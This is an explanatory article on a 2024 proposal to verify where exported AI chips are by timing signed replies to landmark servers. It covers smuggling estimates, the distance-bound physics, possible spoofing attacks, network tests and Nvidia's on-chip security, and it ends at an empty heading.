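# Brass and Aarne's 2024 proposal to verify the location of AI chips by signal delay

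## The smuggling problem and what the report proposed

Delay-based location verification is a proposed way to check where an exported AI chip is. AI chips are specialised processors, many designed by the American company Nvidia, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The chip exchanges signed messages with a landmark, a trusted server in a known place, and the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the idea in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. They wrote for regulators who want to know where controlled chips end up. They also urged chip designers to try the method without waiting for a mandate, starting with the chips that smugglers are most likely to want.

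Brass and Aarne's main finding is that such a scheme looks "both feasible and relatively cheap" in the near future, and that it needs only software on the chip. They thought it would probably cost less than $1,000,000 to set up and maintain for several years. They presented the paper as a first introduction and left open the detailed cryptographic design, the number and placement of the landmarks, and who should run the system.

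### Export controls and the gap after sale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, at first chose which chips to restrict based on their arithmetic performance and network bandwidth. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, reducing the bandwidth to comply with the rule but keeping the arithmetic performance roughly the same. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, as the newsletter ChinaTalk recounts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026).

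In January 2026 BIS issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China. The law firm Covington, in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), notes that the change covers Nvidia's H200 when it ships from the United States, but applications to re-export the chip to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. The head of BIS told Congress in July that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported only limited deliveries in August. Even so, finding an H200 in a Chinese data centre no longer proves smuggling by itself,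 because an investigator also has to know whether that chip had a licence.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Secretary judged that these five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Brass and Aarne had argued that governments would have less need for bans and licences covering whole countries if sellers could show where individual chips were.

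Smuggling is easy partly because chips can change hands several times before they reach a user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the supply chain in an interview with Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at each sale. Chinese sellers told journalists that they work with several distributors and use overseas shell companies, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

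Recent cases show how large a single smuggling scheme may be. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that it said had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to ship servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank. Those charges remain allegations. On a smaller scale, Kondi used trade records in *Covert Compute* (2026) to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Kondi also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted chips bundled inside larger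 contracts.

BIS learns of such schemes from licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers' premises. None of these gives it a running record of where chips are after sale. Smugglers have also deceived inspectors with duplicated serial numbers, according to Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. In one unresolved case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to press reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 may be in China or in a warehouse, but nobody has publicly established where they are.

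### How many chips reach China

There was less evidence of smuggling when Brass and Aarne wrote their proposal. In 2023, their colleagues Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird had concluded in IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* that smuggling was happening to a limited extent and might grow. Estimates published since then are far higher, but very uncertain. Two of them count chips in "H100-equivalents", which measure computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, so one newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

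| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | about 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly 2024–25 | H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

In CSET's newsletter, Tavenner gives a figure of "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025 and attributes it only to "one estimate". The figure most likely comes from the median of 466,000 chips published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is closer, but it measures computing power, not the number of chips.

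Epoch AI estimated its median in two ways. On the export side, its researchers added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000. They reduced this total to account for doubtful allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips but allowed for 10% to 80%, and this guess accounts for much of the width of the final range. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

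The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's numbers for vendors and their sales. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents once its model included the Super Micro charges. Even the known cases do not provide a firm minimum, because courts have yet to test most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of chips, but the evidence does not show whether the total is closer to 200,000 or a million.

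These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk put this remote access at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggling. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, but location verification cannot detect them because the chips are where their owners say they are.

### What regulators would do with a location

Location verification is a kind of attestation, which is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity or state to a distant party. Brass and Aarne compare it to the registers that phone networks keep. Every mobile phone has a unique number and sends it when it joins a network, and the network turns the phone away if the number is on a list of stolen devices. For AI chips, they list five things that regulators could do:

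1. Verify that a chip is not in a particular place, such as a country under export controls. A failed check could also point investigators to the shipping firm or shell company that handled the chip.
2. Verify that a chip is in the place its owner declared. This depends on a chip registry, a central record of each chip's identity, owner and declared location, which other researchers had proposed in 2023.
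3. Find a chip without any prior claim about where it is. Regulators could use this to notice large clusters of chips that someone might be using to train an AI model.
4. Notice chips that report suspiciously: chips that never report, chips that stop, or chips that give an absurd position such as the middle of the Pacific.
5. Notice that a chip has probably moved, because its usual reply time has changed. A data centre that changes its network connections can produce the same signal, so this is only a reason to look further.

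The first item is by far the easiest, and Brass and Aarne treated it separately as the anti-smuggling geolocation problem. They thought a solution to it was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. They thought the general geolocation problem, finding a chip with no prior information about where it is, still had several unresolved difficulties.

Investigators would mainly use a suspicious result to decide where to spend their time. Brass and Aarne also discuss "region locking", in which a chip slows down or stops working when it cannot verify its location, much as some printers do not work with cartridges sold in another region. Their main finding does not depend on region locking, which would need further controls built into the chip.

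Brass and Aarne insist that the mechanism lets owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, and that this is not invasive, unilateral monitoring. Their description fits the first two uses well, since an owner who has complied wants to be able to prove it. It fits the third less well, because a regulator looks for chips with no prior claim for its own purposes. Owners also can't freely decline once a government makes the replies a condition of export, or a chip locks itself without them. Brass and Aarne do list oversight and civil liberties among the questions they had not answered.

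### Why the least precise method

Brass and Aarne sort methods of locating a distant device into three types. In asset-reported methods, the device calculates its own position from outside signals and reports it. GPS, the familiar example, is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres. Topology-based methods infer a position from the infrastructure around the device, such as cell towers, Wi-Fi routers or internet addresses, and are accurate to about 50 to 500 metres in good conditions. Delay-based methods time messages between the device and landmarks. Their precision ranges from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, and the better end of that range requires many well-placed landmarks.

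Delay-based methods are by far the least precise of the three families, but Brass and Aarne prefer them because the other two are so easy to fool. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so a receiver will accept false ones from a nearby transmitter. One research team built such an attack for about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. A separate demonstration against a topology-based method cost less than $120. Both families are also poorly suited to data centres, because metal and radio interference block satellite signals, and a topology-based method would typically need an antenna on a chip that has little room for one.

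A smuggler needs the chip to look closer to the landmark than it is, and a shorter delay is harder to fake than a longer one. The chip signs its reply with an on-chip key, a secret number unique to that chip and held in its secure hardware, so a machine closer to the landmark cannot answer in its place unless someone has extracted the key. The smuggler can hold the reply back, but this only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to get the message there sooner, and no signal can travel faster than light. However, ordinary internet traffic travels well below that limit, and Brass and Aarne acknowledge that a smuggler could exploit the difference with a fast private line.

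The method's imprecision matters less for export controls than it would for most purposes, because the question is usually which country a chip is in. But it is a problem near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a method with an error of several hundred kilometres cannot tell which of the two a chip is in.

CSET researchers ranked the methods similarly in 2026. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay-based checks (which CSET calls "ping-based") currently met all four criteria. GPS and topology-based methods did not meet the security criterion.

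### Who would try to defeat it

How secure a scheme has to be depends on who is attacking it. Brass and Aarne take three classes of attacker from a 2024 report on secure chips that Aarne wrote with Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The classes differ in how much attackers can spend and how much they fear being caught.

Minimally adversarial actors spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. Brass and Aarne give US technology companies as an example and think basic security measures are enough for them. Even GPS might work, since a firm with a reputation to protect has little to gain from forging a GPS signal.

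Covertly adversarial actors will put substantial resources into an attack but still want to hide it. Examples are international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, such as China's Huawei or the Russian internet company VK. Brass and Aarne call for "exceptionally secure" software or hardware against such actors. Most of the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have described, with its front companies and disguised servers, belongs in this class, so an anti-smuggling scheme should be judged by this standard. A software-only scheme would have to meet it using the security hardware already in chips.

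Openly adversarial actors, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, have large resources and do not care whether anyone finds out. Only provably secure technology would hold against them. Brass and Aarne expect delay-based verification to raise such an actor's costs and catch an occasional mistake, but they do not claim that it is provably secure.

Any of these adversaries could attack in two ways. One is to block the report, by stopping the chip from answering or cutting its connection to the landmarks. The regulator then gets no location, but the chip's silence is one of the five warning signs. The other is to falsify the location, which Brass and Aarne call spoofing. A company might run a chip in Kaliningrad and make it appear to be in Gdansk, where the registry says it should be. Or it might run one in China and make it appear to be anywhere else. Falsifying is harder than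 blocking but more dangerous to the scheme, because a regulator who accepts the false location has no reason to investigate.

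## How a signed reply limits a chip's distance

### One exchange, step by step

Cryptographers first used timed replies to limit distance on a much smaller scale. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, showed how one party can set an upper limit on its distance to another, for instance when someone identifies themselves electronically at the entrance to a building. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a similar exchange between an AI chip and a server:

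1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its on-chip key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives, checks that the signature comes from that chip's key and calculates the round-trip time.

The random number stops the chip from preparing its answer in advance. As Rasmussen and Čapkun explain in *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, a device can't answer a challenge before receiving it, so it can delay its reply but can't send it early.

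Brass and Aarne want each chip to have an on-chip key and software to communicate with the landmarks, but they leave open the protocol, the exact location of the keys and which side starts the exchange. For simplicity, they describe the chip sending the first message, containing the current time, but they note that the landmark could start instead and that the choice might affect security. Whichever side opens the connection, the landmark should send the challenge, because otherwise it must rely on the chip's own timestamp for when the message left.

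Brass and Aarne also leave open whether the landmark, as well as the chip, must prove its identity. If the landmark checks the location, proof from the chip is enough for the distance bound. With region locking, the chip determines whether to run, so it must verify that the nearby server is genuine. A maker of security processors makes this point in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

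The only clock the scheme needs is the landmark's. Timing a one-way journey directly would require synchronised clocks at the landmark and the chip, and the chip's owner would control one of them. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot rule out such methods in *CPV*, a scheme for checking where internet users are, because a dishonest user can exploit them. Brass and Aarne list precise timekeeping among the features a chip might need, but add that the landmarks could do all the timing. A region-locked chip might still need a reliable clock to measure the time since it last verified its location.

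A landmark that times the round trip has to halve it to estimate the one-way delay. The two directions often take different times, which makes the estimate less accurate. The distance limit still holds, because the signal covers the distance twice and can't exceed the speed of light in either direction. If the outward journey takes 4 milliseconds (ms) and the return takes 8 ms, half the total is 6 ms, which gives a looser limit than the outward journey alone would.

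The chip can reply only once it is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the method therefore gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

### From delay to distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 kilometres per second. That is 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives Brass and Aarne's formula:

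D = 200 × T

Here D is the distance bound in kilometres and T is the one-way delay in milliseconds. Since T is half the round-trip time, each millisecond of the round trip adds 100 kilometres to D. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge is sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

The formula treats all of the delay as travel time, but the chip also needs time to sign, and the host computer's software, the network card and the routers along the way add more. One extra millisecond makes the round trip 11 ms and raises the bound to 1,100 kilometres, although the chip has not moved. Indirect routes also raise the bound. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm and Munich and covered 11,050 kilometres, although the direct distance is about 7,500. Even with no other delay, the formula would give a bound of 11,050 kilometres.

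All of these errors make the chip seem farther away than it is. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) bases its method on the fact that a message's delay is never less than the time light would need to cover the shortest path in fibre. A landmark can therefore repeat the exchange many times and use only the fastest reply to set the bound.

A designer could get a tighter bound by subtracting the chip's expected signing time. Rasmussen and Čapkun warn that a device that works faster than the verifier assumes could then seem closer than it is. They were measuring distances by radio, where an error of one nanosecond changes the result by about 15 centimetres, so they built hardware that could respond in less than a nanosecond. A scheme that only has to tell countries apart can usually work without subtracting anything.

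A short delay proves that the chip is near, but a chip at any distance can produce a long one. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356 ms round trip shows only that the chip is within 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a round trip longer than 200 ms doesn't rule out any location. A regulator should treat such a reply as inconclusive, not as evidence that the chip is in China.

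### Choosing a speed and placing the landmarks

Brass and Aarne also offer a stricter formula, which uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. No signal can travel faster, whether by cable, radio or satellite. But the same delay gives a maximum distance 50% larger than under the looser formula, so an honest chip has to reply faster to show that it is outside a restricted country. Based on some experiments with real delays, they informally estimated that honest chips might fail this test more than half the time.

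The distance to the nearest restricted territory determines how fast the reply must be. Brass and Aarne call a chip's location "in-coverage" if that distance is greater than D. They present this as a rough rule, and it works well when the landmark and the chip are in the same city. Strictly, the regulator should measure from the landmark, since the chip must lie within a circle centred there. Suppose the landmark is 500 kilometres from a border, the chip is 1,000 kilometres from the same border, and D is 900 kilometres. The chip's location satisfies the rule, but the circle extends 400 kilometres past the border.

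A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres away, only if the round trip took less than 1 ms, or 0.67 ms if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. For a landmark in Seoul to rule out the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 kilometres away, the limits are 6 ms and 4 ms.

Ordinary internet connections are much slower than light in fibre, so the landmark has to be far closer to the chip than these limits. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, gives the example of a 6 ms limit, which corresponds to 900 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum. If real connections take 0.03 ms per kilometre, the landmark must be within 100 kilometres of the chip for an honest reply to arrive in time.

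Brass and Aarne thought several landmarks per region would probably be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, a single landmark might cover only one large city or subregion.

### Finding a chip and ruling out a country

Geolocation in general requires several landmarks. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Circles based on the speed of light in fibre are often too large to be useful, so researchers shrink them by studying the actual speeds of ordinary connections.

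Gueye and colleagues had each landmark measure its delay to the other landmarks, whose positions were known, and plotted the delays against distance. On each plot they drew a "baseline" at the physical limit, 1 ms of round-trip time per 100 kilometres, and a "bestline" as close as possible to the measured points while staying below all of them. The bestline therefore described the best performance of ordinary connections from that landmark. Using it to convert delays into distances, they located computers with a median error below 25 kilometres in Western Europe and below 100 kilometres in the United States. But the bestline is only reliable if the target's connection is no faster than the connections used to draw it.

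Geolocation to detect smuggling needs much less information than finding a chip's exact position. One landmark is enough if it gets a reply fast enough to rule out every restricted country. Brass and Aarne expected this version of the problem to need simpler algorithms and to be harder to manipulate.

Checking a declared location is of intermediate difficulty. Abdou and colleagues tested whether a device was inside a triangle formed by three servers, as its user claimed. Their system rejected 97% of false claims made from more than 200 kilometres away, but the smallest area it could verify was the size of a circle with a radius of about 400 kilometres.

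### Slower and faster replies

An owner can interfere with a general location estimate by slowing the replies. Delaying all of them enlarges the circles and makes the estimate less precise, while delaying them by different amounts for different landmarks can move the estimate to the wrong place. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues that moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

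Whether added delay helps a smuggler depends on what the regulator asks. Suppose a chip in Kaliningrad is registered in Gdansk. If the regulator asks only whether the chip could be in Gdansk, a slow reply will pass, because the larger circle includes both cities. If the regulator asks whether the chip could be in Russia, the same reply fails. Brass and Aarne recommend the second test, with a hard time limit beyond which the regulator cannot rule out a restricted location. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest assuming the worst about slow replies. Under such a rule, a smuggler can add delay to make the result inconclusive, but not to get the chip cleared.

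A smuggler might accept an inconclusive result if many honest chips get one too. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that slow replies would produce a suspiciously broad range of possible locations, which could alert regulators. This argument is convincing only if honest chips usually pass. If half of them failed, a smuggled chip would not stand out. Brass and Aarne admit that it would be very hard to tell whether manipulation or ordinary network conditions had caused a poor estimate.

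Brass and Aarne were more concerned about replies that arrive faster than expected because they travel over "dark fibre", spare optical cable that companies can lease to avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet. Dark fibre could make estimates calibrated on ordinary internet delays unreliable, but it does not affect the hard limit of D = 200 × T. Brass and Aarne do not clearly separate the two.

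Suppose a landmark's bestline allows 2 ms of fixed delay plus 1.5 ms for every 100 kilometres. A chip 1,100 kilometres away with a perfectly direct cable could reply in 11 ms. The bestline would put it 600 kilometres away, which is 500 kilometres too close. The hard limit would give the correct distance of 1,100 kilometres.

Light travels no faster in a private cable than in a public one. The hard limit already assumes a straight cable with no congestion, so a better connection can lower the bound to the true distance but not below it. A chip in a restricted country therefore cannot use dark fibre to pass a correctly set fibre limit. Later papers have continued the confusion. O'Gara and colleagues, and Avellar and Grunewald, list private fibre as a way to make a chip seem closer or somewhere else, without saying that the hard limit would still hold.

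Radio and laser links could defeat a distance limit based on the speed of signals in fibre, because their signals travel through air and space at nearly their speed in a vacuum. They could make a chip 900 kilometres away appear as close as 600 kilometres. Brass and Aarne thought a determined adversary might manage this, but only with far more effort than leasing a cable, and switching between fibre and another medium would use up some of the time saved. They suggested that records of the message's route might expose the attempt. If the threat became serious, regulators could base the limit on the vacuum speed instead.

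Regulators could also weaken the fibre limit by allowing extra time for honest chips. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) explain in *5G CATS* that variation in honest replies forces a verifier to set a looser limit, and that each extra millisecond gives an attacker about 100 kilometres to exploit. For a landmark 800 kilometres from a restricted country, the correct limit is 8 ms. If the regulator accepts replies of up to 10 ms because honest chips often need that long, the circle extends 200 kilometres into the restricted country, and a chip there with a good private connection might pass. Putting a landmark closer to the honest chips is safer.

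### Compromised landmarks and copied keys

The distance bound also assumes that the landmark reports the time honestly. Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) point out in *BFT-PoLoc* that an honest landmark can overestimate the delay but not underestimate it, because nobody can forge the signed reply, while a corrupt landmark can report any delay it likes. An attacker who controls a landmark could report a short delay for a distant chip, whatever signal speed the verifier assumes.

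Sheng and colleagues deal with this by using many servers and discarding some of the tightest limits, in proportion to the share of servers that might be corrupt. With 450 servers, they could confirm the claimed location to within 100 kilometres for about 45% of honest devices and to within 1,000 kilometres for about 95%. An anti-smuggling scheme with one landmark per city could not discard readings, because it would have none left. Brass and Aarne instead recommend strict physical and software security for the landmarks. They note that landmarks inside China would give more precise locations but would be easier for the Chinese military to reach.

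A copied key also defeats the reasoning, because the landmark may correctly measure the distance to the wrong machine. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, stress that the verifier must know the reply comes from the intended chip, since a decoy could otherwise answer while the real chip is elsewhere. Brass and Aarne state this assumption explicitly.

### What imperfect verification could deter

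Besides hard time limits, Brass and Aarne propose two main defences, the first of which is a chip registry. An adversary would then need chips registered close to where they really are, or would have to fake a much more specific location. A registry would also help with inconclusive results, because a chip that never passes deserves attention if others in the same data centre regularly do.

Brass and Aarne also recommend placing many landmarks close to areas of interest. This would help more chips pass when their declared location is true, and allow more precise checks, perhaps even of individual data centres. But the network would cost more and have more servers to protect. Avellar and Grunewald recommended the same two defences in 2026.

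Brass and Aarne compared location verification to a spam filter, which people find useful because it catches most crude attempts, even though more sophisticated ones get through. They thought an imperfect system would deter minimally adversarial actors but would not reliably stop openly adversarial states.

Brass and Aarne thought the system would "probably" be enough to deter covertly adversarial actors, the class that includes most known smugglers. They reasoned that such actors would struggle to make their false locations plausible every time. This is reasonable for manipulated delays but does not apply to copied keys. A decoy with a copied key in the right city could give a plausible answer every time, so deterrence also depends on how hard it is to extract a key from a chip.

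## Tests on real networks and Nvidia hardware

### Two imaginary chips and a landmark in Osaka

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method with two imaginary chips, both bought by Japanese companies. One company installs its chip in a data centre in central Tokyo. The other resells its chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. In both cases the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The example uses real delays from WonderNetwork, a company that publishes average reply times between data centres in different cities.

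| Chip's location | One-way delay to Osaka | Bound at 200 km per ms | Bound at 300 km per ms | Actual distance from Osaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km | about 400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km | about 1,360 km |

Using the fibre limit, Brass and Aarne concluded that the Tokyo chip could not plausibly be in China. They could not rule out China for the Shanghai chip, so they thought an investigator should look into it. Their written calculation mistakenly multiplies milliseconds by 200,000, the speed in kilometres per second, but the distances they give are correct.

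The Tokyo chip passes very narrowly. The part of China nearest to Osaka is the border area around Hunchun in the far north-east, about 955 kilometres away. The circle of possible locations stops roughly 25 kilometres short of it, so another quarter of a millisecond on the round trip would have made the result inconclusive. The circle also includes part of North Korea, which Brass and Aarne dismiss because the country is so poorly connected that a signal from there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms. The circle just reaches the Russian coast near Nakhodka, about 910 kilometres from Osaka, but they do not mention Russia.

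With the stricter vacuum limit, the Tokyo chip fails, because its bound grows to about 1,400 kilometres, which is enough to reach Shanghai.

A landmark in Tokyo would solve this problem, and Brass and Aarne left one out only for the sake of the exercise. If the landmark received a reply with a one-way delay of 1 ms, the chip could be at most 200 kilometres away by the speed of light in fibre, or 300 kilometres by its speed in a vacuum. The nearest restricted territory is more than 900 kilometres from Tokyo, so the chip would pass either test, even if its reply were considerably slower.

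The example shows that real delays between cities can be short enough to be useful. Even over a straight cable, a signal from Shanghai would take 6.8 ms to reach Osaka, and the Tokyo chip's average was well below that. But nobody tested an actual chip, only WonderNetwork's servers sending ordinary replies. An AI chip would also need time to sign its reply, which could easily use up the quarter of a millisecond to spare. On the other hand, the figures are averages, so a landmark that kept only its fastest reply would get a somewhat tighter bound.

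### How often honest chips would fail

Brass and Aarne give little support for their estimate that more than half of honest chips might fail the vacuum limit. They do not list the cities they tried or give a count. The failure rate would also depend on where the landmarks were, as the Tokyo example shows, so their figure is only a warning that many honest chips could fail. They give no failure rate for the fibre limit.

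Indirect routes are one reason to expect many failures. For the message that went from Moscow to New York through Stockholm and Munich, the speed of light in a vacuum would give an upper bound of almost 16,600 kilometres, more than twice the direct distance.

*Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, by Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, provides a better measure of how far the public internet falls short of the physical limit. In December 2022 they compared the distance between each pair of 780 landmarks in RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, with the fastest reply time between them. The fastest connection covered 153 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, an honest chip's bound would be about 1.3 times its true distance with the fibre formula and about twice its true distance with the vacuum formula. WonderNetwork's average speeds are much lower, at about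 85 kilometres per millisecond between Tokyo and Osaka and 56 between Shanghai and Osaka.

Adding distant landmarks helps little. Cho and colleagues cite earlier research that found that once the one-way delay exceeds 30 ms, detours and congestion usually affect it more than distance does. But a few landmarks close to the target can locate it to within tens of kilometres. Existing public landmarks are concentrated in the wrong places for export controls. Of the 780, 438 were in Europe and 149 in North America, compared with 122 in all of Asia and 18 in Africa.

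Cho and colleagues also tested how few landmarks they needed. They checked whether 559 commercial VPN servers were in the countries their operators claimed, and accepted each claim unless a reply was too fast for it to be true. Fourteen randomly chosen landmarks gave the same answer as the full set 90% of the time. A more carefully chosen set of about 250 landmarks, 32% of the total, matched the full set completely. Whenever a smaller set disagreed, it had accepted a claim that the full set rejected. An anti-smuggling scheme would instead reject a claim if the replies were too slow to confirm it, so using too few landmarks could lead it to reject true claims from honest owners.

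### Accuracy in earlier and recent tests

Some older systems had errors small enough to tell most countries apart. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2021) had the servers of an anonymity network called Nym time their connections to one another, with no trusted landmarks. Each server exchanged messages with roughly 40 to 80 others, and the system estimated that server's most likely position. The median error was 60 kilometres on the live network. In a simulation of more difficult conditions, it was 103 kilometres, and the system identified the correct country for 92% of servers.

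These results are encouraging, but placing 8% of servers in the wrong country would be a serious problem for an enforcement agency with thousands of chips to check. A best estimate of position can also be wrong in either direction, unlike a distance bound. Brass and Aarne cite a 2023 algorithm with a median error below 10 kilometres, but it needed very well-distributed landmarks.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, ran delay tests on rented machines that contained AI chips. They used the fibre limit and RIPE Atlas landmarks to check whether the machines were where the cloud companies claimed. They tested one machine with a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and another with a much older V100.

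| Machine | Landmarks that responded | Radius of the tightest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 false sites rejected |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Claimed site accepted; 9 of 11 false sites rejected |

The B200 and V100 tests used almost the same number of landmarks, but the B200's location was about six times as precise because one landmark was very close and got a reply in 0.79 ms. In the Sofia test, the smallest circle could cover much of a continent, and the method could not rule out Reykjavik as the location.

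One of the B200's 169 landmarks reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registered location was wrong and discarded the reading because it disagreed with the others. A scheme with one landmark per city could not rule out a bad reading this way, so its operator would need to be certain of each landmark's position and security.

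These tests covered the network but not a chip that signs its replies. The landmarks timed an ordinary response from the computer that housed the B200. The chip took no part in the timed exchange, so the 44 kilometres applies to that computer's network connection.

### The security features already on the chips

Brass and Aarne's claim that the scheme needs only new software depends on the security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips. They thought these modules could "likely" store the on-chip key and answer challenges after an update to the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip.

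Brass and Aarne pointed to two features of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI companies use. The GPUs contain a security processor, code-named Peregrine, that can perform cryptographic operations. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that supports attestation and lets programs run privately. Brass and Aarne were less sure about AMD, but thought its GPUs probably had some form of security processor.

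Which chips a location-verification scheme can cover may depend on their age. According to Nvidia's developer site, its chips have authenticated their firmware since the V100, and the next two generations added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions. Hopper, the H100's generation, was the first with a root of trust on the chip itself, which is the foundation for all its other security checks. Hopper chips can also prove which firmware they started with. The A100, from the previous generation, lacks both features, so a software update could not add A100s to a scheme that depends on them.

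James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, thought the update would not be much work for Nvidia. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the secret key is directly on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic about the H100. It says the chip appears to have protection against firmware rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old version that may have known flaws, but that this protection is probably not secure enough and new chips could be needed. The paper's standard is stricter than Brass and Aarne's because treaty verification has to withstand attacks by governments. Even so, a smuggler who can reinstall old firmware might be able to undo a software-only scheme.

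### Whether the chip can answer by itself

Brass and Aarne describe the chip as communicating with the landmark, but a GPU normally sits inside a server and relies on the server's main processor, the host, to run the operating system and handle network traffic. Current attestation also relies on the host. According to the documentation for Intel's GPU-checking service, client software collects the evidence from the GPU's driver, a program on the host, and sends it for verification.

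Relaying messages through the host is safe if the GPU signs the landmark's random number, because the delay then covers the full round trip to the GPU. The design fails if the host answers the timed challenge itself and sends the GPU's attestation separately, because the distance bound then applies only to the host and the GPU could be in another country.

Attestation could also be too slow. Nvidia describes it as typically "a one-time startup event" that combines a report from the GPU with measurements from the host processor. A delay matters little at startup, but a landmark needs a reply within milliseconds. If an H100 took 10 ms to sign a reply and return it through its driver, this would add 1,000 kilometres to the distance bound, and the Tokyo chip would fail the test from Osaka.

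### The H100 prototype

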